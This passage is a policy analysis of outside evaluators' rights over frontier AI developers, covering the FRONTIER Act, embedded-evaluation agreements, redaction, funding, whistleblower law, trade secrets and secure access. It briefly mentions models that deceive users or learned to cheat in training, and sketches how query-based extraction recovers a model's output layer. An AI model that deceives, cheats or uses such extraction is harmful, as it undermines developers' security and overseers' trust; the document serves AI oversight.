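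The FRONTIER Act has a milder version of both features. It restricts state law on transparency, auditing and incident reporting, and it makes the Secretary's emergency order the only way federal officials can restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The dispute over Anthropic's draft matters to verifiers, even though Calvin's criticisms were not about access, because developers have less to fear from a verifier's findings if the government can rarely act on them.

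### State laws and bills

The two best-known state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, do not give any private body a claim to access. Under both, the company decides which outsiders to admit and what to show them. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Newsom vetoed it.

A frontier safety bill had also passed in Illinois by early June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Khan reports that OpenAI, in its federal blueprint that month, named Illinois's SB 315 and the California and New York laws among the recent and pending state laws that it said Congress should adopt nationally before overriding the states.

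New York's proposed Assembly Bill 11636 would give a hired verifier the company's state filings and unredacted documents. The verifier could use these to check whether the company's public and private statements match. To check whether the statements are true, it would also need logs, staff interviews and the models themselves. The FRONTIER Act's access clause covers these more clearly.

The FRONTIER Act would probably prevent New York from adopting such a law. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside assessment and incident reporting. The word "new" makes the effect on existing laws uncertain, and a court might have to settle the question. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* reads the provision as stopping states from passing new laws, while Rep. Lori Trahan's office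 says it is aimed at the existing laws of California and New York and at Illinois's SB 315.

After criticism of an earlier draft, the FRONTIER Act's sponsors narrowed the range of state laws it would affect. That draft would have restricted states for only three years, but the Act sets no end date. States would permanently give up their power to create access claims in exchange for a federal claim that Congress could later weaken.

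Verifiers could still benefit from this exchange. One strong national entitlement would be easier to use than several different state ones, and the proposed federal access is broader than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It would be a bad exchange if the federal system were never put into practice. A clause keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty began would answer AVERI's objection and preserve the national standard.

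### How far the analogy with financial audit holds

Financial auditors have much more to work with than AI verifiers, although supporters of AI verification often compare the two. Accounting standards specify when a company may count a sale as revenue. Auditing standards describe how to collect evidence, and UK auditors must register with a supervised professional body. Auditors can also check a company's records against outside ones, such as a bank's confirmation of its balance, whereas AI verifiers have no comparable outside record against which to check a developer's monitoring logs.

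AI evaluators have few settled equivalents. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult to build, and that people disagree about which risks are most important. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers would judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent verifiers with the same evidence could easily reach opposite conclusions.

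The comparison works better for the bill's annual compliance audit. Its auditor would examine records and conduct to check whether a company had followed its own published framework. If the company promised in its framework to run a test before every release, an auditor can find out whether it did. But a company can make this audit easier to pass by promising less, and passing would not show that its models were safe.

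The history of financial audit suggests that lawmakers need not wait for standards before giving evaluators legal entitlements. The Companies Act 1900 gave British auditors access to the books at all times and entitled them to explanations from directors and officers, but the profession issued its first formal accounting standard only in 1971. It did so partly because of a scandal over Associated Electrical Industries (AEI). During a takeover fight in 1967, AEI forecast a yearly profit of £10 million, but after the takeover its accounts showed a loss of about £4.5 million. Accountants attributed roughly two-thirds of the difference to matters of judgment. Access had not prevented that disagreement, but decades of experience with companies' books helped show which judgments needed common rules.

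Standards and access together do not guarantee a good audit. KPMG approved the accounts of the construction company Carillion in March 2017, less than a year before it collapsed. Britain's audit regulator later fined KPMG £21 million for failing to gather enough evidence or properly question management's judgments. Statute entitled KPMG to demand that evidence. A verifier that wants to keep its client may likewise fail to request everything the law allows.

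Missing standards would cause a more immediate problem under the FRONTIER Act, because the verifier is entitled only to information that is "reasonably necessary". Financial auditors can cite established practice when they ask for bank statements, but if a verifier asked for a model's activations, an engineer might testify that activation-based tests don't work. The licensing system offers a partial solution, because the developer would find it much harder to argue that the verifier didn't need activations if the Under Secretary had approved a plan that included those tests. Verifiers should therefore describe the access each method requires when they apply for a licence, before they have a client who might object.

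## Protection from the developer's control: publication, payment and dismissal

A licensed verifier under the FRONTIER Act could demand a developer's logs, but the developer would still choose the verifier and decide whether to hire it again. Evaluators who work by agreement have less protection. A developer that dislikes their work can remove the evidence from their report, end the engagement, or hire someone more accommodating next time. If nothing limits these powers, evaluators have access only as long as the developer wishes, and they know this when they decide what to write.

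Past cooperation gives an evaluator little assurance of future access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. The UK AI Security Institute had tested an earlier Claude model by agreement, but an agreement to test one model does not give the evaluator a claim to test the next.

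### What "no editorial control" has to mean

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September 2026 that external evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). To have that right securely, an evaluator needs two entitlements:

- Privilege(evaluator, developer, publish the findings)
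- Immunity(evaluator, developer, that privilege)

The immunity stops the developer from later imposing a duty of silence on the evaluator, for example by marking a finding confidential after reading her draft. If she had only the privilege, the developer could end her freedom to publish by objecting.

Many agreements, like those for METR's pilot with four companies, protect the evaluator's conclusions but let the developer withhold non-public facts. The evaluator can then write that a risk is high but may have to leave out why. A developer with a right to approve the whole report has even more control, because the evaluator has a duty not to publish unless the developer releases her from it.

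A promise not to retaliate gives the evaluator a claim, which protects her differently from an immunity. If the developer cancels her contract after a damaging report, she has to prove that the report was the reason, and the developer can attribute the cancellation to its budget. If she had an immunity against early termination, she wouldn't have to prove any motive.

But the claim can cover conduct that the immunity doesn't, such as a lawsuit meant to exhaust the evaluator's money or a refusal to consider her for next year's work. She therefore needs an immunity for the current engagement and a claim for what happens afterwards.

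### Embedded evaluation: the promises

Amodei's remark came from an essay that called on the industry to slow down. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded on September 12 by pledging to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, noted that the company had not named a partner or set terms of access.

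Evaluators published their own terms. More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter asking for:

- full editorial control, with redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety
- unfiltered communication with the company's board
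- protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding that would continue after an unflattering report
- access equivalent to that of senior staff who do comparable risk assessments

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify each of a developer's specific safety claims and report the results publicly. This would make selective redaction easier to notice, because readers would know which claims had no reported result. Neither the letter nor the principles bind a developer that hasn't agreed to them.

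### Embedded evaluation: the terms

When they had to negotiate actual agreements, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The companies feared that findings would reveal trade secrets and that embedded staff would take secrets to rivals. Another person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what companies regard as crucial intellectual property.

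Stan (2026) adds in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that both companies wanted strict control until at least October 5, and that Anthropic's talks with some reviewers seemed to have progressed by October 8. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, findings and publications. It said it kept a right to review and approve new firms' reports while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

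The account of the talks depends on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed in its reply that it kept editorial control over some evaluators. A new firm also has the least reputation to bargain with, and a bad first report could lose it the chance to write a second. Anthropic may reasonably worry that newcomers will misread its systems, but it could address that worry by commenting on drafts without having the power to block them.

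The negotiators also discussed having company employees watch the embedded teams, and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer may catch leaks, but staff will probably speak less freely with one present. Such a ban would make an evaluator more dependent on a single developer. It would also complicate studies like METR's pilot, which covered four companies, unless it applied only to individual staff.

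Anthropic announced terms with METR on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some information would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. It would therefore show this information to evaluators, who would publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic could still require some redactions. 春夏冬's Japanese report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) describes their access as close to that of Anthropic's own risk team and says the company cannot veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

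On November 16, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. The most detailed public terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks on site from early December to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can use a handful of models and read raw chains of thought, but says this access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

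Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The second restriction is more serious, because the models used in the Hugging Face attack included one that OpenAI never meant to release. If Transluce found a similar problem in an internal model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but it could not tell the public.

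Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer engagement, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. According to the terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

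This rule has a sensible purpose, because one engineer's offhand remark may be wrong, but it can keep anything that only interviews reveal out of the report. OpenAI also approves employees in advance for conversations with Apollo. If anyone else approaches Apollo's team, the team must inform OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. An engineer therefore can't quietly raise a concern through Apollo.

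| Document | Promise about publication | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, September | Key findings "without editorial control" | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's statements, September | "Editorial independence" | OpenAI |
| Apollo Research's principles, September 30 | Public results for each safety claim | Apollo, but developers need not follow them |
| Anthropic's terms for METR, October 15 | No veto over the risk analysis; some redactions | Both parties for the current agreement; Anthropic alone for later invitations |
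| OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, November | Editorial control; redactions; nothing on internal-only models | Both parties for the pilot; OpenAI alone for extra access |
| OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, November | Two reports; redactions; limits on using employee conversations | Both parties for the pilot; OpenAI alone for confirming employees' statements |

The agreements are narrower than the September promises but harder to withdraw. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to meet other staff, and that the company expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027. Until they sign an agreement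 for it, Transluce has no claim to the broader access they have discussed.

### Redaction in METR's reviews

The redactions in METR's earlier reviews mattered little. After its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, Sato, who works at METR, listed the omissions: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them had affected METR's conclusions or tone. He also thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review a report that METR did not intend as "a robust formal oversight artifact".

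Later in 2025, METR began reviewing Anthropic's own risk reports. It could now also read the private version and tell the public whether the company's redactions were justified. In its March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) examined five redactions. It assessed whether Anthropic had stated its reasons, whether those reasons outweighed the value of disclosure, and whether the missing material was important to the argument.

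These criteria help only when a company has removed something from a text. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May, Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on specific redactions. But Anthropic's report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and monitoring. METR asked more than two dozen questions and tried to mark where its conclusions depended on non-public evidence. It also published both its original review and the updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's report and included an appendix on the differences between the two reviews (METR, 2026). Readers can therefore check whether METR softened its view after the company responded.

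On October 20, METR published a review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. On November 5, it published a review of the section on automated research, for which Anthropic had shown it a private version of the report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November review, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information. METR says it described every redaction important to its conclusions.

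Redaction was most extensive in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about 15 interviews, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They attributed most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, to AI.

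Anthropic had the same power to redact this assessment, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had a right to disclose redactions, and used it to publish a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

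Anthropic's reason is a good one for this subject, because evidence about why a company's research is speeding up may also show competitors how to speed up theirs, which is the danger that METR was assessing. But withholding this evidence also protects Anthropic's commercial position, and readers can't tell which redactions safety required. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers who saw it might have reasonably reached a different conclusion from METR's.

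METR's control over its conclusions was still valuable. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. In the private version, the company gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". If METR had not been free to publish that criticism, it would have known that the public statement was misleading but been unable to correct it.

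A better agreement would limit the developer's power to redact. The AI Evaluator Forum's time limit would suit the November assessment well, since information about Anthropic's research in 2026 will be much less useful to competitors in 2028. The parties could also let someone outside the company read the full text in confidence and decide on disputed passages. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce partly does this, because Transluce can take redaction disputes to the Safety and Security Committee. But the committee belongs to the foundation that oversees OpenAI, so a regulator or an arbitrator would be more independent.

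### Who chooses and who pays

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator and pays for the work. When it announced this, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic later wrote that evaluators should neither hold equity in the company they assess nor depend on it financially or operationally.

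Accenture's fee may be a smaller problem than its other business with Anthropic. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a partnership that included training about 30,000 Accenture staff on Claude and a joint investment in designing new products for clients. A consultancy of Accenture's size can afford to lose an evaluation contract, but a report that Claude was unsafe could damage services Accenture sells. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter says evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the developer, and Accenture appears to fail that condition.

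Some nonprofits refuse payment. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Transluce isn't taking payment from OpenAI either, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Apollo Research addresses individual conflicts of interest by removing anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from the evaluation of it.

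An evaluator that refuses a fee still depends on the developer's invitation. Each member of Transluce's embedded team also needs OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are proper grounds, but a company could use them to exclude a known critic. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down.

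Paying evaluators from a common fund would help most if developers also lost the power to choose them, because a lenient evaluator would otherwise still get more work. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested a combined reform in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less.

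This is strong evidence that selection and payment affect what auditors report, but the researchers changed several things at once, so it doesn't show the effect of pooled payment alone. Pollution readings are also easier to recheck than a judgment about a model's alignment. Assigning evaluators at random would be harder for frontier AI because so few organisations have the skills. A public body could instead choose from a short list, based on each evaluator's expertise and conflicts of interest.

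Government funding would make evaluators independent of developers but expose them to politics. A levy on developers, fixed by law, would be more stable than an annual budget. Public companies already provide most of the funding for the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, through fees proportional to their market value. A company that dislikes an inspection can't reduce its fee in response.

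### Pressure on auditors and their removal

American and British law both protect financial auditors from the companies that hire them. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 prohibits a company's officers and directors from coercing, manipulating, misleading or fraudulently influencing an auditor in order to make the company's accounts materially misleading. When the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) wrote rules under the Act, its examples of such conduct included threatening to cancel the auditor's other contracts and trying to have a partner removed from the audit because she objected to the company's accounting.

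The Act imposes a duty on the company's managers, but only the SEC can enforce it in civil proceedings. An auditor who loses her engagement after a threat can complain to the SEC, but the dismissal stands. Other American rules make dismissal less attractive. At listed companies, a committee of independent directors hires, pays and oversees the auditor. A company that changes auditors must announce it within four business days and disclose certain recent disagreements. It must also ask the former auditor for a letter stating whether she agrees with its account.

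In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 denies directors the power to remove an auditor before her term ends. Shareholders can remove her by a simple majority, whatever her contract says, although she can still claim compensation. In Hohfeld's terms, she has an immunity against the directors and a liability to the shareholders. The vote requires 28 days' notice, and she can have her written response sent to shareholders or read out at the meeting. If the company removes her over a disagreement about accounting treatment or audit procedure, the Act treats this as unfairly prejudicial to shareholders, who can ask a court for a remedy.

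AI developers could adopt the British arrangement by contract. Managers would lose the power to dismiss an evaluator midway, and only an independent board committee could do so, after giving reasons and hearing her reply. The White House accord already commits its six signatories to having a board-level committee review safety reports, so they would not need to create a new one. A statute would give stronger protection, since it could also require the developer to announce the dismissal and allow the evaluator to publish her account of it.

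Neither country's rules guarantee an auditor another term. Auditors can tolerate this partly because the company must hire a successor, who will have the same legal entitlements. But a developer that uses evaluators voluntarily can drop a strict one without hiring another.

### Whistleblower protection

An evaluator who can't publish an urgent finding may still be able to report it to the authorities, and so may the employees she works with. California's SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It covers reports of a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or of a violation of the Act's rules for developers. Employees can make these reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, or colleagues with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

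SB 53 protects these employees in two ways. It bars a developer from making a rule or contract that prevents such a report, so a court would probably refuse to enforce a confidentiality clause against an employee who makes one. This amounts to an immunity against being bound to silence. The law also bars the developer from retaliating, which gives the employee a claim she can enforce herself. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

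SB 53's whistleblower rules don't protect outside evaluators, even those embedded with a developer, because they are employed by organizations such as METR or Apollo and not by the developer. The rules also don't list outside evaluators among the people to whom an employee may safely report, so an OpenAI engineer who took a concern to Apollo without approval would have to find protection elsewhere.

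The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects more people, but against fewer consequences. Under the Act, no individual is liable under federal or state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This protects evaluators as well as employees. But the Act doesn't protect disclosure to the press or the public, and a model may be dangerous without violating any law. The Act also doesn't address contract claims, so a developer could still try to sue an evaluator for breaching a confidentiality agreement, though a court might refuse, on public policy grounds, to enforce the agreement against a report to the authorities.

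European law comes closer to what embedded evaluators need. Since August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of infringements of the AI Act. It protects self-employed people and those who work for contractors as well as employees, and nobody can waive its protections by contract. It can also protect a public disclosure if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. An evaluator would still need reasonable grounds to believe that her report was true and concerned a breach of EU law.

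## What developers may withhold: trade secrets, security and constitutional limits

Anthropic and OpenAI were both worried about trade secrets when they tried to control what embedded evaluators could publish. Developers have entitlements too, and any law that gives an evaluator a claim to a log or a model takes away the developer's privilege to withhold it. The developer may still have a claim that the evaluator keep the log secret. In the United States, the developer also has some immunities, because the Constitution denies legislatures the power to impose certain duties.

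These limits affect inspection by the state, access for a private verifier, and publication in different ways.

| Limit | Inspection by the state | Access for a private verifier | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Allows it | Allows it, but the verifier must keep the secret | Restricts it; the government may have to pay |
| Security | Affects where and how it happens | Affects where and how it happens | Justifies omitting hazardous details |
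| Fourth Amendment | Requires a chance of review before any penalty | Probably the same if a statute compels access | Doesn't apply |
| First Amendment | Restricts duties to write opinions more than duties to hand over records | The same | Restricts duties on the developer to publish |
| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Allows it, but officials must keep secrets | Binds anyone who helps to apply the Act | Restricts what recipients may reveal |

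### Trade secrets

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, a trade secret is information that its owner takes reasonable measures to keep secret and that is valuable because others don't know it. A frontier model's weights and training methods usually qualify. The owner has a claim against misappropriation, which means acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft or bribery, or using or disclosing it in breach of a duty of secrecy. The owner has no claim against someone who discovers the same thing independently or by reverse engineering.

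*Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) likewise treats testing a publicly available product as a lawful way to acquire a trade secret. An evaluator who works out something about a released model from its answers hasn't stolen a trade secret, though she may have broken the terms of service.

Neither law gives a developer a reason to refuse an official demand. The U.S. Code provisions do not prohibit otherwise lawful activity by a government body, and the European Union directive leaves in place rules that require disclosure to authorities in the public interest. These exceptions do not mention private verifiers, so a law intended to give them access should expressly authorise it.

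Compelled disclosure need not destroy a trade secret. An owner loses the secret by revealing it to people who have no duty to protect it, but a verifier bound to confidentiality has that duty, as do the developer's own engineers. If she breaches it, the developer can seek an injunction and damages, plus up to twice those damages if she acted wilfully and maliciously. The trade-secret objection therefore justifies imposing a duty of secrecy on the verifier, but it doesn't defeat a claim to confidential access.

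Publication is harder, because a developer can call almost anything a secret. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) warns that companies that overclaim secrecy can undermine transparency duties under the AI Act. The American definition of a trade secret covers only information that others could profit from knowing, which suggests a test. A finding that a model deceives its users embarrasses the developer but rarely gives a competitor anything to use, though details of the training method that caused the deception might. An evaluator should normally be free to publish the finding, even if she has to leave out the method.

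### When the government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property. In *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data needed to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the Environmental Protection Agency disclose much of this data and use some of it to assess competitors' products. Whether this was a taking depended on what protection the law guaranteed when Monsanto submitted the data.

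| Date of submission | What the law then promised | Would disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing explicit | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes, if it broke the promise and Monsanto received too little compensation |
| From October 1, 1978 | Confidentiality only within limits stated in the law | No |

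Even for the middle period, the Court refused to block disclosure, because Monsanto could seek compensation afterwards. In Hohfeld's terms, Monsanto had no immunity. The government had the power to disclose the data, but would have a duty to pay Monsanto if it did so.

A legislature can therefore avoid most of the cost by announcing its terms in advance. If it wants to publish AI incident reports after five years, for example, it should say so before developers file them. If it promises permanent secrecy and later discloses the reports, it may have to compensate the developers.

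The comparison with pesticides is weaker for models used only internally. Monsanto submitted its data voluntarily in exchange for permission to sell its products, whereas a developer that uses a model only internally gets no such permission. The Court has since read *Monsanto* narrowly. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), it refused to treat the ordinary sale of raisins as a special benefit for which growers could be made to give up part of their crop, although it distinguished raisins from hazardous products. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish cigarette companies' secret ingredient lists. But a secret keeps nearly all its value after a confidential review, so these cases are a much better argument against publication than against giving evaluators access.

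### Confidentiality in the EU AI Act

*Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and "any other natural or legal person involved in the application of this Regulation" to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. In particular, they must protect trade secrets and source code, the effectiveness of inspections, investigations and audits, and national security. *Recital 167* gives the reason as "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities.

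This duty falls on the people who receive the information. The developer gains a claim to secrecy but no privilege of refusing the request. An expert whom the Commission appoints to test a model is clearly bound. It's less clear whether an evaluator hired under the Code of Practice is "involved in the application" of the Act, but her contract will normally bind her anyway.

*Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) describes a system in which more sensitive information goes to narrower audiences under confidentiality. The public gets a summary of the training content, for example, while authorities can see more. This makes deep access easier to justify, but it also prevents outsiders from telling whether an authority ignored alarming evidence. Article 78 has an exception for the cases listed in Article 5 of the trade secrets directive, which include revealing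 wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. An evaluator could rely on it in a serious case, but she would be taking a legal risk. Requiring the AI Office to publish its conclusions, with the secrets removed, would be a better safeguard.

### The security case against deep access

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer can't take them back. Leaked training methods could help a rival build a similar model. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. An evaluator's findings may themselves be dangerous, such as a reliable way to get the model's help with a biological weapon.

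Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, tried to match such threats to kinds of access. The paper, published by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, draws on three workshops and on consultations with 39 experts, including developers and evaluators. Google supported the project. The paper covers closed models and excludes access by government regulators. The table gives most of the paper's ratings, and a dash means the paper gives none.

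| Access | Theft of the model | Reconstructing its methods | Tampering | Bypassing safeguards | Harmful use | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | Medium | Low | – | High | Medium | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | High | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | Medium | High |
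| Test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |

"High" means that an attack would be much harder without this kind of access, not that an attack is likely, and Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative. The high rating for bypassing safeguards through queries, for instance, is little evidence of a risk specific to evaluators, because every customer of a released model can send queries too.

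The matrix also puts reading activations and reading weights in the same row. The high rating for theft is based on the risk of someone copying the weights, but an evaluator can run a lie detector on the developer's server without being able to copy them. In the paper's closest example of a leak through researchers, Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers in 2023, and its weights soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. That is a good reason not to send evaluators a copy of the weights, but it is little evidence about experiments that leave the weights on the developer's server. Most of the paper's other examples, such as a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets, do not involve outside evaluation.

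Some leaks are possible without any file. Hurel and colleagues cite work in which Nicholas Carlini and others stole part of a commercial language model by querying it. The basic idea is simple. A model's last step computes its logits as

z = Wh

where h is a list of d internal numbers and W is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than d. However many lists of logits an outsider collects, no more than d of them can be linearly independent, so she can find d by counting. The lists also reveal W, up to a change of coordinates. W is only a small part of a large model, but this explains why developers hesitate to release every logit. An evaluator who only wants the probability of one harmful reply doesn't need them all, so the developer can give her that probability and withhold the rest.

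### How secure access works

The RUSI paper recommends protections such as personnel screening, hardware security keys, credentials that expire automatically, session logs, and environments that block data export. Contracts would add duties to destroy data and report breaches. These measures make deep access safer, but most also limit what the evaluator can do.

| Method | How it works | What the evaluator can't do |
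|---|---|---|
| Controlled remote access | The developer's servers run her experiments and return approved results | Copy the weights, run experiments the system doesn't support, or be sure which model answered |
| Secure enclave | Isolated hardware runs her tests on the model and hides each side's material from the other | Inspect the weights directly or follow up freely on an odd result |
| Differential privacy | The developer adds random noise to statistics about its data | Find an individual document |
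| On-site work | She uses the developer's machines on its premises | Take evidence away, use all her own tools, or repeat a test after she leaves |

*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) uses "de facto white-box" for access that lets an evaluator run any process on a model without copying its parameters. The evaluator still depends on the developer to run the right model. A secure enclave can reduce this dependence by producing a signed record of the software and model file it used. If the developer has to publish a fingerprint of the model file it releases, the evaluator can check it against the record.

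Differential privacy protects individual records. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the noisy procedure that answers questions about them. For every set of possible answers S, the procedure must satisfy

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S)

With a small ε, differential privacy makes the answers to queries almost equally likely whether or not a given record is in the data. This works well for an evaluator who wants to know roughly how much of the training data concerns biology. It is useless to an investigator looking for the few training episodes that taught an agent to cheat, because it is designed to hide such records. She needs to search the data itself, probably on site.

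In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell preferred on-site evaluation but considered it "currently unfeasible". METR has since worked on site at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so developers would now struggle to argue that it is impossible. On-site access is best suited to incident investigations, because the investigator can follow leads from one document to the next without the developer sending any documents outside.

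Some security measures threaten the evaluator's independence. Session logs let the developer see what the evaluator is testing, and private evaluators, unlike the European Commission, have no power to require the developer to switch logging off. An outside custodian could hold the logs and open them only if there were evidence of theft. Query limits and expiry dates can also be strict enough to make the tests worthless, so the contract should provide for extensions.

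Evaluators should not be free to publish hazardous findings in full. An evaluator who finds a reliable route to a weapon should quickly tell the developer and a competent authority, and publish only that the safeguard failed. Hurel and colleagues propose a deadline measured in hours for telling the developer. The evaluator should also have a duty to tell the authority, because the developer might otherwise do nothing.

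Security is therefore a good reason to deny most private evaluators their own copy of the weights, but it doesn't justify refusing an experiment that the developer can run on its own servers. The RUSI paper's first recommendation is "Do not let security concerns impede safety-critical evaluation".

### The Frontier Model Forum's position

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, is more cautious. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) supports outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to internal work, not a replacement. It describes three uses: checking the developer's own tests, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. Under its recommendations, assessors should receive "only the minimum information necessary", and should first show that they can keep it secure.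 The developer should protect its weights and training data.

Under this approach, assessors still get access only by invitation. The Forum presents the report as a description of current practice, not a set of standards, and some Forum members have since given evaluators more access than the report describes.

Sharing the minimum necessary is a sensible principle, since unnecessary access creates risk without improving the assessment. But if the developer decides what is necessary, it may set the minimum too low, for reasons the Forum itself gives. The Forum says that repeating a developer's tests may require a nearly identical model and full documentation, including the exact prompts and scoring rules. It also warns that documents describe how a system was meant to work, which may not be how it works in practice. Both points favour having the assessor explain what she needs and an independent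 party settle disputes. The Forum's principle can then limit the size of a request without giving the developer a veto over it.

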